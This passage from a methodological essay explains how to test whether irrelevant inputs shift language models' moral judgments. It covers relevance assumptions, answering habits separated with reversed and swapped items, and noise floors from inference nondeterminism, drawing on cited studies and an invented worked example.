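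A larger survey, reported by Sauter and Schirmer (2026) in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave a different result. Its 132 participants each saw only one version of any scenario. Vivid descriptions of a victim's suffering made them 10.5 percentage points more likely to favour breaking a moral rule to help. This shows that emotional wording can change people's moral judgments, but it doesn't test distractors either, because suffering is clearly relevant.

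Even a comparison with thousands of people would not settle whether remorse is relevant. It would show how people respond to remorse and whether models respond differently, but whether people ought to respond that way is a moral question. Here, remorse raised the ratings given by all four people and by most of the models.

### Why a model may treat an input as relevant

A second difficulty affects even inputs that seem clearly irrelevant. People normally assume that whatever someone tells them is there for a reason. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of relation, one of his rules of conversation, speakers should keep what they say relevant. In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's later version of the idea, information comes with a "guarantee of relevance". *Judgement in a social context* (Schwarz, 1993) applies this version to psychology experiments. Experimenters break Grice's rule when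 they deliberately present useless information, but participants don't know that and try to use it.

Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, tested this with 44 German students. The students read a description of a man picked at random from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. The description mentioned hobbies such as mathematical puzzles but was of little use for the estimate. Students who believed a psychologist had written it gave an average estimate of 76%. Those who believed a computer had assembled it from randomly drawn sentences gave an average of 40%, much closer to the actual 30% share of engineers.

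When the researchers presented the task as a statistics problem, the difference shrank and reversed. The average was then 55% for a description by a researcher and 74% for one drawn by the computer, though this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps random selection sounded like good practice in that setting. With only 11 students in each condition, the experiment calls for the same caution as the small studies of social priming.

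In two experiments with different tasks, uninformative material influenced people less when they had reason to doubt its relevance. Schwarz describes an experiment by Wright and Wells in which people judged a writer's real opinion from an essay, even though the writer had not chosen which side to argue. They relied on the essay less after a warning that some of their material had been picked at random and might not be relevant. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), useless details weakened the effect of useful information on people's opinions of a product, but not when the experiment gave them reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied.

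Language models learn from text written by people who mostly follow these rules. In a story, an early detail about a filthy kitchen usually matters later. So a model that treats a prompt's first paragraph as relevant to the question that follows may be reading the prompt in the ordinary way.

Shaw and colleagues' prompts encouraged this reading. They took short emotional stories from a psychological database and removed extreme ones, such as those about a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. Then they rewrote the stories in the second person to match their moral questions, and joined each story to a question with the word "Later". They intended the gap in time to make the story less relevant, but the wording also turns the story and the question into a single narrative about one person, in which an unpleasant morning can help explain what that person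 does in the afternoon.

When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning after a story about an untidy roommate, the model wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered how this could affect the choice. It was predicting what a person in that mood would do, although the experiment was meant to measure the model's own judgment of what is right. Such a shift may still be undesirable, but it comes partly from an ambiguous question.

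In their rating prompt, Saim and Jiang presented all three versions together and told the models to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". In a second experiment, Schwarz and colleagues found that people gave more weight to whatever varied between the cases they saw. A model that gave all three versions the same rating would be ignoring the one feature it had been told to consider.

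### Checks on relevance and their limits

The most direct check is to have independent raters who do not know the hypothesis read each input with its question and say whether the input would justify a different answer. Including some obviously relevant inputs would show whether the raters are paying attention. Shaw and colleagues reviewed their distractors themselves and acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. They combined 30 stories with 1,367 short moral scenarios to make about 41,000 pairs, which is far too many to rate individually. A tester could have raters judge a random sample, along with the pairs on which the model's answer changed most.

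Raters will often disagree about whether an input is relevant. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) had three people label 500 word-picture pairs as unrelated, weakly related or clearly matched. All three gave the same label to only 46% of the pairs. Their agreement was 0.40 on a measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The raters were also co-authors, so they knew what the paper was testing. Deciding whether a picture matters to a moral question is probably even harder. Pairs on which raters disagree are best analysed separately.

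A human comparison group is also useful, and Jiang and colleagues provide a better example of one than Saim and Jiang do. In Jiang and colleagues' study, which had nothing to do with values, fifty people rated from 1 to 7 how easily words brought a mental image to mind. Each word appeared with either a blank picture or a retrieved one, and no one rated the same word twice, so they couldn't compare the two versions. Pictures that the raters had labelled unrelated raised people's ratings by an average of 0.05 points and those of five vision-language models by 0.30 to 1.65. The difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five models.

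That result makes it hard to argue that the models were responding to the pictures as people would. But a human group only shows what influences people, and people can be influenced by things they would not defend as reasons. It can therefore supplement the relevance ratings but can't replace them.

Testers can also place the input outside the question. For two of their three sets of questions, Shaw and colleagues put the story in the system prompt, a block of text before the conversation that developers normally use for standing instructions. This kept the story out of the scene, and these questions were about other people's conduct. Most of the models' answers still shifted. But the system prompt is an awkward place for irrelevant material, because a model has good reason to treat text there as guidance for everything that follows. An earlier, finished exchange on another subject would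 be more natural, though a model may still carry over its tone or details.

Finally, the prompt can state that the input is unrelated. Jiang and colleagues told the models that the picture might be irrelevant and to rate only the word. This instruction reduced errors most consistently for words that are hard to picture, but it worsened some ratings of concrete words. When Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore morally irrelevant context, the effect of the stories did not reliably shrink, and for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B it grew.

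A model told to ignore irrelevant context must still decide what is irrelevant. It would be clearer to tell the model that a computer picked the paragraph at random and that the paragraph has no connection with the question. If the answers still shift, it is less likely that they do so because the model assumes the paragraph was there for a reason. If the shift disappears, the model may have been treating the paragraph as relevant, or the warning may have made it answer more cautiously. Testers should report results with and without the warning, because people seldom add one in ordinary use.

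## Checking that the questions measure values and not answering habits

Even a clearly irrelevant photograph can change a moral score without changing how the model weighs the two acts, because the score also depends on the model's answering habits. These are tendencies to favour one end of a scale, one letter or one position regardless of the question's content. In the invented example, A was always the rule-following act, so a tendency to avoid A could explain the fall in the score.

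The tester can check this by repeating all 200 questions with the two acts swapped. Suppose that without a picture, the model picks the rule-following act 90% of the time in either order. With the photograph of rubbish, the model picks that act 84% of the time when the act is option A and 88% when it is option B. The fall is 6 percentage points in one order and 2 in the other, so part of the photograph's effect depends on the act's letter. Personality researchers have a standard way to separate that part from the rest.

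### Forward- and reverse-worded items

Many personality questionnaires mix forward- and reverse-worded items. For neuroticism, a forward item might be "I worry about things" and a reverse item "I keep my cool." An anxious person will tend to agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as a formula for respondent i's answer to item j:

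x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait (such as neuroticism), b_i is the answering habit and ε_ij is noise. The value of k_j is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the habit pushes them in the same direction. Averaged over many items, forward answers come to about θ + b and reverse answers to about 2m − θ + b. Half the difference between these averages gives the trait, and half their sum gives the habit:

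trait = m + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

habit = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − m

For example, a model might average 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse items of a five-point neuroticism scale. Reverse-scoring turns the 3.4 into 2.6, and averaging that with 4.2 gives a trait score of 3.4. The model's raw answers average 3.8, which is 0.8 above the scale's midpoint of 3, so it leans towards agreement by 0.8 points. A questionnaire with only forward items would have given it 4.2, which looks highly neurotic.

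The same formulas work for the photograph if we use the percentage of times the model picks A as the answer and 50% as the midpoint. A question is then forward when A is the rule-following act and reverse when A is the rule-breaking act.

| Condition | Picks A when A follows the rule | Picks A when A breaks the rule | Rule-following score | Lean towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No picture | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0 points |
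| Photograph of rubbish | 84% | 12% | 86% | −2 points |

The rule-following score falls from 90% to 86%, so 4 points of the original 6-point fall come from the content of the options. The other 2 points come from a shift away from answering A. Both estimates are uncertain. If the fall in each order has a standard error of about 2 points, the standard error of each estimate is about 1.4 points, and the 2-point shift could easily be chance.

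### How much of the difference between models is habit

Meyer and colleagues applied this method to 56 models, 46 of them open (with 1 to 70 billion parameters) and 10 commercial. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire, and 24 measured attitudes to risk, some through choices between gambles. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people for the personality questionnaire and 1,507 for the risk instruments.

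They then compared forward and reverse averages across respondents. The correlation should be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward averages should have low reverse averages, and positive if they differ mainly in answering habits, because both averages should be high or low together. On the five personality traits, the correlations ran from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models.

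Under the response model, habit accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variation between respondents, where r is this correlation. That is 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% of the variation between models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out lowers the models' range only to about 78 to 87%.

These percentages describe differences between models, not how much habit shaped any one answer. If developers had trained every model to be equally agreeable, habit could explain most of the remaining differences even if each model responded to the items' content. But most of the models' trait scores were close to the midpoint, which suggests that many responded only weakly to that content.

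Answering habits can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Researchers often check reliability by testing whether answers to different items correlate. On instruments made up almost entirely of forward items, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61, which would normally count as good evidence of a single underlying trait. On balanced instruments, the correlation fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse items had a correlation of −0.95 with the models' apparent reliability, but only −0.41 with people's.

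Better models had weaker answering habits, though the evidence is limited. Among the open models, the habits weakened only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant. The commercial models' habits matched the typical person's in strength on two of the five personality traits but were about twice as strong on two others.

Meyer and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Models often misread negations, which are common in reverse items, but leaving out items with negations barely changed the results. They used greedy decoding, which can make a slight preference look strong, but the link between reverse items and reliability also held when they used the models' probabilities instead.

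The study covered only personality and risk, so it is less clear how far the result extends to values. Items such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a language model, and a model may rely more on answering habits when a question does not apply to it. It might rely on them less when given a concrete moral choice.

### Stable profiles can be stable habits

Other work from 2026 seems to support the opposite conclusion. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. A classifier identified which model had produced a set of answers 81 to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on answers in one language and tested on the other, it was still right up to 78% of the time. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and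 colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian. Scores on several personality scales were very stable across repeated runs and temperature settings, while scores for symptoms such as anxiety varied more.

These results mostly do not conflict with those of Meyer and colleagues, because answering habits can also be stable. A model that answers 4 to everything is easy to recognise and will get the same score every time. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's habits were consistent within a questionnaire. A stable profile is therefore good evidence that models differ, but not that they differ in the trait named on the questionnaire.

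However, answering habits can't explain everything in these profiles. Shao and colleagues found that most models gave more weight to fairness and avoiding harm than to purity, authority and loyalty. A general lean towards high ratings would have raised all five. This is compatible with the 81 to 90% figure, which concerns only how models differ, not the values they share.

The best evidence that models differ in more than their answering habits comes from *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026). In the study, ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality, producing 74.9 million ratings. The analysis splits each rating into the part shared across models for that word, the model's general tendency to rate high or low on that scale, the model's specific response to that word, and noise. These word-specific responses explained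 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender.

That method removes a constant lean but not every kind of habit. If a model favours the ends of the scale, it will rate some words unusually high and others unusually low, and the analysis will count this as a reaction to those words. Even so, the study makes it likely that models differ in how they respond to content. Wulff co-wrote both papers, and Meyer and colleagues recommend the word ratings over human questionnaires. The two studies suggest that models really do differ, but that ordinary questionnaires mostly measure habits.

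### Yes, no and doing nothing

With moral questions, it can also be hard to tell whether a model's lean toward one answer is a habit or a value. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 moral situations in two versions each. One situation involves a friend and a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to intervene. A model that favours a quick death should answer yes to the first and no to the second, and a model that opposes it should do the reverse.

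Eight models answered no to both versions in 6 to 55% of cases, depending on the model. The highest rate was for Gemma-3-12B, a larger relative of the Gemma model that Shaw and colleagues tested with pictures. Lee and colleagues used atypical situations, chosen because a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers to them. The average rate was about 30% on these situations and 17% on a random selection.

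In this test, "no" always meant doing nothing. The models may have a habit of saying no, or they may prefer not to intervene, which many people would consider a moral view. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides some evidence of a habit. In English, models leaned towards "no" whether it expressed agreement or disagreement.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences by testing ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an act, and others whether it opposed the act. Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and in some tests replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B. The strength of each influence is scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means no influence.

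With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lean of −0.91, almost the strongest possible towards "no". Of this, −0.70 was due to the word and −0.21 to its position. With neutral labels, the model showed almost no preference for affirming or denying. GPT-5.6-Luna had a negligible lean of −0.08 on ordinary yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In a yes/no question, affirming always means saying "yes", so a lean against the word can cancel out a lean towards affirming. Comparing answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" would therefore have missed GPT-5.6-Luna's lean towards affirming.

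The models' views could still be measured despite these habits. Huang also had the models rate each option on several numerical scales and, separately, state a decision in their own words. The two methods gave closely matching results for which side the models favoured in each dilemma (a typical correlation of 0.87). The habits affected answers most when a model was nearly undecided and least when it had a clear preference.

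### How a habit can look like a political position

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, shows how much a political score can depend on the test. He gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing ones. He then gave eight leading models official summaries of 48 national referendums and asked them to vote. In these votes, most of the eight were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. On Smartvote, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte more, by 22 points.

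Two of the models voted no on most referendums, Grok 4.20 on 94% and Mistral Large on 83%, and both rejected left-wing and right-wing proposals at similar rates. A yes vote usually means change, and the left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that always votes no will seem less left-wing regardless of how it answers other questions.

Barmettler interprets the two models' votes as an aversion to change. For Mistral Large, a habit tied to particular words seems at least as likely, because its share of "yes" votes was 17% in German, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure is unreliable because the model refused 42% of the questions in that language, but a stable aversion to change should not vary so much between languages.

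The other six models did not clearly favour either answer, so habit can explain only part of the move to the centre. The two tests also covered different proposals and had different answer scales. Some models may have remembered the results, as GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 98% of cases. Barmettler argues that memory would not explain the change in which parties the models agreed with, but it could if voters had mostly followed the advice of the centrist parties.

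Further training on non-political text can also shift a model's political score. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied a popular 62-statement test that gives one score for economic views and one for social views. They trained four small models further on either political or non-political text. Both kinds of text often changed the scores, with no consistent difference between them. A change in the score is therefore weak evidence of a change in political views, though the study didn't separate answering habits from political views and so can't show which of them changed.

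### Irrelevant text can move the habit itself

A constant answering habit would matter less in the photograph test, because it would affect the answers both with and without the photograph. The greater risk is that the added input changes the habit. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found such a change on factual questions, which don't involve values.

Researchers tested four small vision-language models with yes/no questions about pictures, such as whether an object was present. After each question they added a random sentence from Wikipedia, about 21 words long on average. They had first removed sentences containing words such as "yes" and "no", and used software to exclude any that seemed related to the picture. The models answered "yes" less often in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, by 1.3 to 16.8 percentage points.

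To see how this happened, Wang and colleagues calculated a decision margin for each question, which is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". It is positive when the model favours "yes", negative when it favours "no" and zero when the two are equally likely. A straight line described the effect of the added text well:

margin with text ≈ a × margin without text + b

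The slope a was usually below 1, which means that the text weakened the model's preference in either direction. The constant b was usually negative on these questions, which indicates a lean towards "no". For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one set of questions, a was 0.71 and b was −1.24. The new tipping point was therefore an original margin of 1.24 / 0.71 = 1.75, or a probability of about 85% for "yes". If the model had originally favoured "yes" less strongly than this, its answer tended to change to "no".

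This makes it plausible that a yes/no test of values could show a shift that has nothing to do with values. But the lean depended heavily on the details of the test:

- When the answers were "true" and "false", the text made LLaVA lean towards "true", so the lean was not a general tendency to deny.
- When the text came before the question, as in most studies of distractors, the lean almost disappeared (b = 0.08), and only 3.7% of the answers changed, compared with 14.5% when it came after.
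- The words introducing the text had an effect of their own. An introduction saying that a caption was possibly related to the picture changed 13.5% of the answers even with no caption after it.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. On the same set of questions, LLaVA's share of "yes" answers fell by only 1.8 points in the main results, but from 47% to 25% in a later check. Even without added text, the share differed (41% and 47%), so the two analyses must have asked or scored the questions differently. The models were small, and Wang and colleagues did not test moral or political questions. Their study is a good reason to check for a change in answering habits, but it is not evidence that such a change explains the results of any particular study of values.

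### Reversed items, swapped options and factual questions

Swapping the options controls for bias towards a letter or a position. The check is easy to do, and it matters because even small changes to labels can change moral answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" can have this effect.

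Swapping the order of the options does not correct for a tendency to agree. Kovač and colleagues shuffled the options, but if a paragraph about music had made GPT-3.5 more inclined to choose "Very much like me", its score would still have risen on any value whose items all pointed the same way. To check for this, a tester could use reversed items, asking whether it is acceptable to leave a hit-and-run victim at the roadside and, in a separate conversation, whether it is unacceptable. The tester should then calculate both the trait and the tendency to agree, with and without the distractor, and report how much each one changed.

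Reversed questions are not always exact opposites. A model that neither approves nor opposes an act can reasonably answer no to both, which would look like an answering habit. Where possible, the tester can also let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model classify it. When Huang did this, 97.5% of the answers contained a clear decision, and two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of those they both scored.

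A distractor might also make a model less decisive, and neither swapping nor reversing would reveal this. In the formula from Wang and colleagues, a slope of about 0.83 with no lean would reduce a 90% preference for the rule-following act to 86%, the same 4-point fall that remained after the swap in the invented example. LLaVA showed a stronger effect when text came before the question, with a slope of 0.76.

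Asking factual questions alongside the moral ones can help distinguish a change in values from a general loss of decisiveness. The factual questions should have the same format and be shown with the same photograph, and the model should answer about 90% of them correctly when the photograph is absent. If that figure also falls to 86% with the photograph, the photograph has probably made the model less decisive about everything. If it stays at 90%, the fall on the moral questions is more likely to involve their content. The factual questions must not be too easy, because the same loss of decisiveness would lower a score of 99.9% by only about 0.2 points, which the tester would probably miss.

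## Measuring how often answers change when nothing has been changed

Some answers that change after a tester adds a photograph would have changed without it. Before attributing changes to the photograph, the tester needs to know the noise floor, which is how often answers differ between repeated runs of an identical prompt.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling. At temperature zero there is no random draw, so every run should give the same answer, but rounding can still make runs differ.

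Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Companies that run language models process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies this as the main reason that answers vary at temperature zero. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

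The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used slower software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. Fixing the random seed does not prevent the variation, because the seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of chips can also alter the output.

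Rounding changes the chosen token only when two tokens are almost equally likely, so it will rarely change a single-letter answer unless the model is nearly undecided. If the model writes a long explanation first, rounding can change the text at many more points.

### A reliability check that failed

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes a planned study of whether a language model could judge arithmetic solutions from partial working. The model first had to pass preregistered checks. For one check, the researchers sent 100 requests again, unchanged to the last byte, at least a day later. The model had to rank ten candidate solutions in the same order at least 99 times. It did so 78 times, and the project stopped there.

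When they later repeated the 100 requests five times a day on two days, typical agreement between runs was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so the delay did not explain the disagreement. Typical agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four providers. On a separate server running software designed to remove the effect of batch size, 1.3% of rankings differed between runs when the server was otherwise idle, and 10.8% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests.

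A ranking of ten solutions is fragile, because swapping any two neighbours counts as a disagreement. The model's top choice was the same in 95 of the original 100 repeats, which is a better guide to questions with two options. In an earlier check, the model's probability estimates typically moved by only 0.007 between repeats, but many solutions had almost identical estimates, so their order changed easily.

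The task had nothing to do with values, so these percentages don't carry over to moral questions. Zhu and Zhang set the 99% threshold without measuring the noise floor, a mistake that could easily occur in tests of moral questions too. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown that the model could not meet the threshold.

Noise floors differ so much between tests that a tester can't use one from another study. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model chose between pairs of statements from political science studies, and 98.6% of its choices stayed the same when the researchers repeated 493 requests. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which covers 50 models, only 70.5% of answers matched when a questionnaire repeated an item with an identical prompt.

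### Thousands of Reddit dilemmas

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) give the most detailed comparison of noise with the effects of small edits. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post at a temperature of 0.4. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, both or neither were to blame, or that more information was needed.

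Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven new versions of each post, which led to 129,156 further verdicts. The new versions were of three kinds:

- Three surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant sentence.
- Two versions changed the narration. One retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang.
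- Six persuasion cues added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

The surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, the new narration 24.3% and the persuasion cues 10.8%. The published noise floor was 8.3%, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of the surface edits was largely within the noise.

The surface edits come closest to testing unrelated inputs. Adding a sentence of up to 20 tokens, such as "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season", changed 8.1% of verdicts. Altering a trivial detail, such as the time of day, changed 6.9%. Removing a sentence changed 7.9%, but some of the removed sentences may have mattered. In one example, Gemini removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

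Two reviewers checked 100 of the new versions and agreed that the central conflict was intact in all of them, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

### Two ways of counting disagreement

Pooling the figures hides differences between models. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after 7.3% of surface edits, almost twice its published noise floor of 3.9%. Oddly, DeepSeek's verdicts seem to have changed more often when the post stayed the same (13.4%) than after a surface edit (8.2%).

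The two figures count different things. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the noise floor by running each original post three times and counting a disagreement unless all three verdicts matched. They measured the flip rate by running each edited post once and comparing the verdict with the majority of the three original runs. Three runs give more chances for an unusual verdict than one.

If a model gives one verdict on a post 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the probability that three runs don't all match is 1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³, or about 14%. The probability that a fourth run differs from the majority of the first three is about 6%. When a model gives only two verdicts on a post, this second probability is always between a third and two thirds of the first. Multiplying the published noise floors by a third and by two thirds therefore gives a rough range that can be compared with the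 flip rates.

| Model | Surface edits | New narration | Persuasion cues | Published noise floor | Comparable noise floor (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

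On this basis, surface edits changed more verdicts than chance would for every model except perhaps DeepSeek, with a pooled excess of about 2 to 5 percentage points. So the edits probably did affect some verdicts, though not many, contrary to the published conclusion.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, avoided most of this problem by scoring repeats and edits in almost the same way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and ran every version ten times. The models departed from their usual choice in 3% of exact repeats and in fewer than 9% of runs with reworded dilemmas. As a positive control, the researchers reversed ethically important details, such as which treatment the patient preferred, and the models' choices flipped much more often.

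Chandak and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the rewordings and the exact repeats. But their test compares ranks, so it could miss extra flips that occurred in only a few dilemmas.

The choice of questions also affects the noise floor. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the posts 15 times each, the posts with the most varied verdicts were also the most likely to flip after an edit. A test that uses difficult dilemmas will therefore have more flips, both between identical runs and after edits, than one that uses easy dilemmas. The tester should measure the noise floor with the same questions, model and settings used to test the distractor. Alternating prompts with and without the distractor also helps, so that a busy period on the server affects both equally.

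### Flips in both directions

Even a correctly measured flip rate can miss a small, steady drift, because it ignores the direction of each change. Suppose two identical runs of 1,000 moral questions differ on 80 of them, with 40 answers moving towards the rule-following act and 40 away from it. With a distractor, 80 answers might again differ, but with 20 moving towards that act and 60 away. The flip rate would match the noise floor, although the share of rule-following answers had fallen by 4 percentage points.

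Many answers can also flip without any overall drift. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave Google's Gemini the profiles of 6,022 voters and asked it to recommend a party to each. On a second run, 15% of the voters got a different recommendation, but each party's share of the recommendations was almost the same. This noise would matter a great deal to a voter who relied on the advice, even though it would barely affect a measurement of Gemini's overall political lean.

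Two tests can have nearly the same flip rate but different drifts. *JEV versus LLMs* reports that reversing the order of two statements changed the model's choice in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The model leaned towards whichever statement came second by 0.036 on the probability scale in the first study, but the lean was only 0.003 in the other.

The persuasion cues in the Reddit study had a flip rate of 10.8%, not much higher than that of the surface edits, but the flips had a clear direction. Cues meant to increase blame moved 1,931 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 601 away. Cues meant to reduce blame backfired, moving 1,404 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 938 away. A narrator's remark about their own conduct can be relevant to a verdict, so these cues do not count as distractors.

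van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the flips after surface edits as largely symmetric, but their own totals suggest a drift. Subtracting the persuasion and narration flips from the total leaves 239 verdicts that moved towards blaming the narrator and 490 that moved away. The difference is 251 out of about 35,000 verdicts, or 0.7 percentage points.

This drift is tiny, and the edits may not have caused it. Taking the majority of three runs tends to filter out the rarer verdict on a post, while a single run does not, so comparing the two can produce a drift even when the posts haven't changed. A fourth run of the original posts, scored in the same way as the edited ones, would have shown whether the edits caused the drift.

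### Changes to the instructions

Changing the instructions affected more verdicts than changing the posts. On 100 original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. The average for all eleven kinds of edit was 12.4%. Having Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering barely improved its consistency between formats.

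Removing the instructions produced the largest change. van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the post and had another model classify the replies. More than half of the verdicts changed, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many replies gave support or practical advice without assigning blame.

The gap between 22% and 12% probably overstates the effect of moving the instructions, however, because the samples differed. The 100 posts included equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other person. Those verdicts were the most stable, so a larger share of the smaller sample was likely to flip anyway. The study does not include a separate noise floor for that sample. The version of the instructions in the system prompt also had shorter definitions of the verdicts, so position was not the only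 difference. Some verdicts may also have changed because of answering habits that depend on the format.

The 24.3% figure for new narration has the same problem. Posts with new narration came with different instructions and answer labels, such as "At fault" in place of the forum's own abbreviations. A change of format can alter many verdicts by itself, so the study can't show how much of the 24.3% came from the narration.

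A test of a distractor should therefore keep the instructions, labels and order identical with and without the added input. Repeating the test in a second format would show whether the distractor's effect depends on the format. Comparing scores from studies that used different instructions is risky, because the change in instructions could easily affect the score more than any photograph does.

### Noise in the invented example

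In the invented example, when the tester asked all 200 questions with the acts in both orders, the photograph of rubbish lowered the rule-following score from 90% to 86%. To measure the noise floor, the tester runs the same 400 prompts again without a picture. Suppose 14 answers (3.5%) differ from the first run, with 8 moving away from the rule-following act and 6 towards it. The score is 89.5%, half a point lower than before.

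Suppose that with the photograph, 30 of the 400 answers (7.5%) differ from the first run, with 23 moving away from the rule-following act and 7 towards it. The net change is 16 answers, which is the 4-point fall. The flip rates of 3.5% and 7.5% each compare one run with one other run, so they can be compared directly.

If the 14 flips between identical runs were equally likely to go either way, the two scores would differ by more than about 1.8 points only 5% of the time. The 4-point fall is well beyond that range. Similarly, 30 flips in random directions would split at least as unevenly as 23 to 7 only about 0.5% of the time. These calculations treat the 400 answers as independent, although each question supplied two of them.

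More runs would make the estimate of the fall more precise, but only up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging runs reduces only the prediction noise. This often helps a lot, because prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, a difference between two models typically had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant when Wang treated single runs as separate samples. Pairing the questions and averaging the runs reduced this to 2 to 4 points.

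In the invented example, the 4-point fall has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the photograph does not change the amount of prediction noise, averaging ten runs with it and ten without would reduce the standard error to about 1.0. A hundred runs of each would hardly reduce it further, so a tester would need more questions to get a more precise estimate.

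## Choosing the comparison inputs, and enough of them

In the invented example, the rule-following score after the earlier checks is still 90% with no picture and 86% with the photograph of rubbish. That 4-point drop combines the effect of the rubbish with the effect of adding any picture. To separate them, the tester repeats the 400 prompts with a photograph of a plain wall. If the score is now 87%, adding a photograph accounts for 3 of the 4 points and the rubbish accounts for 1.

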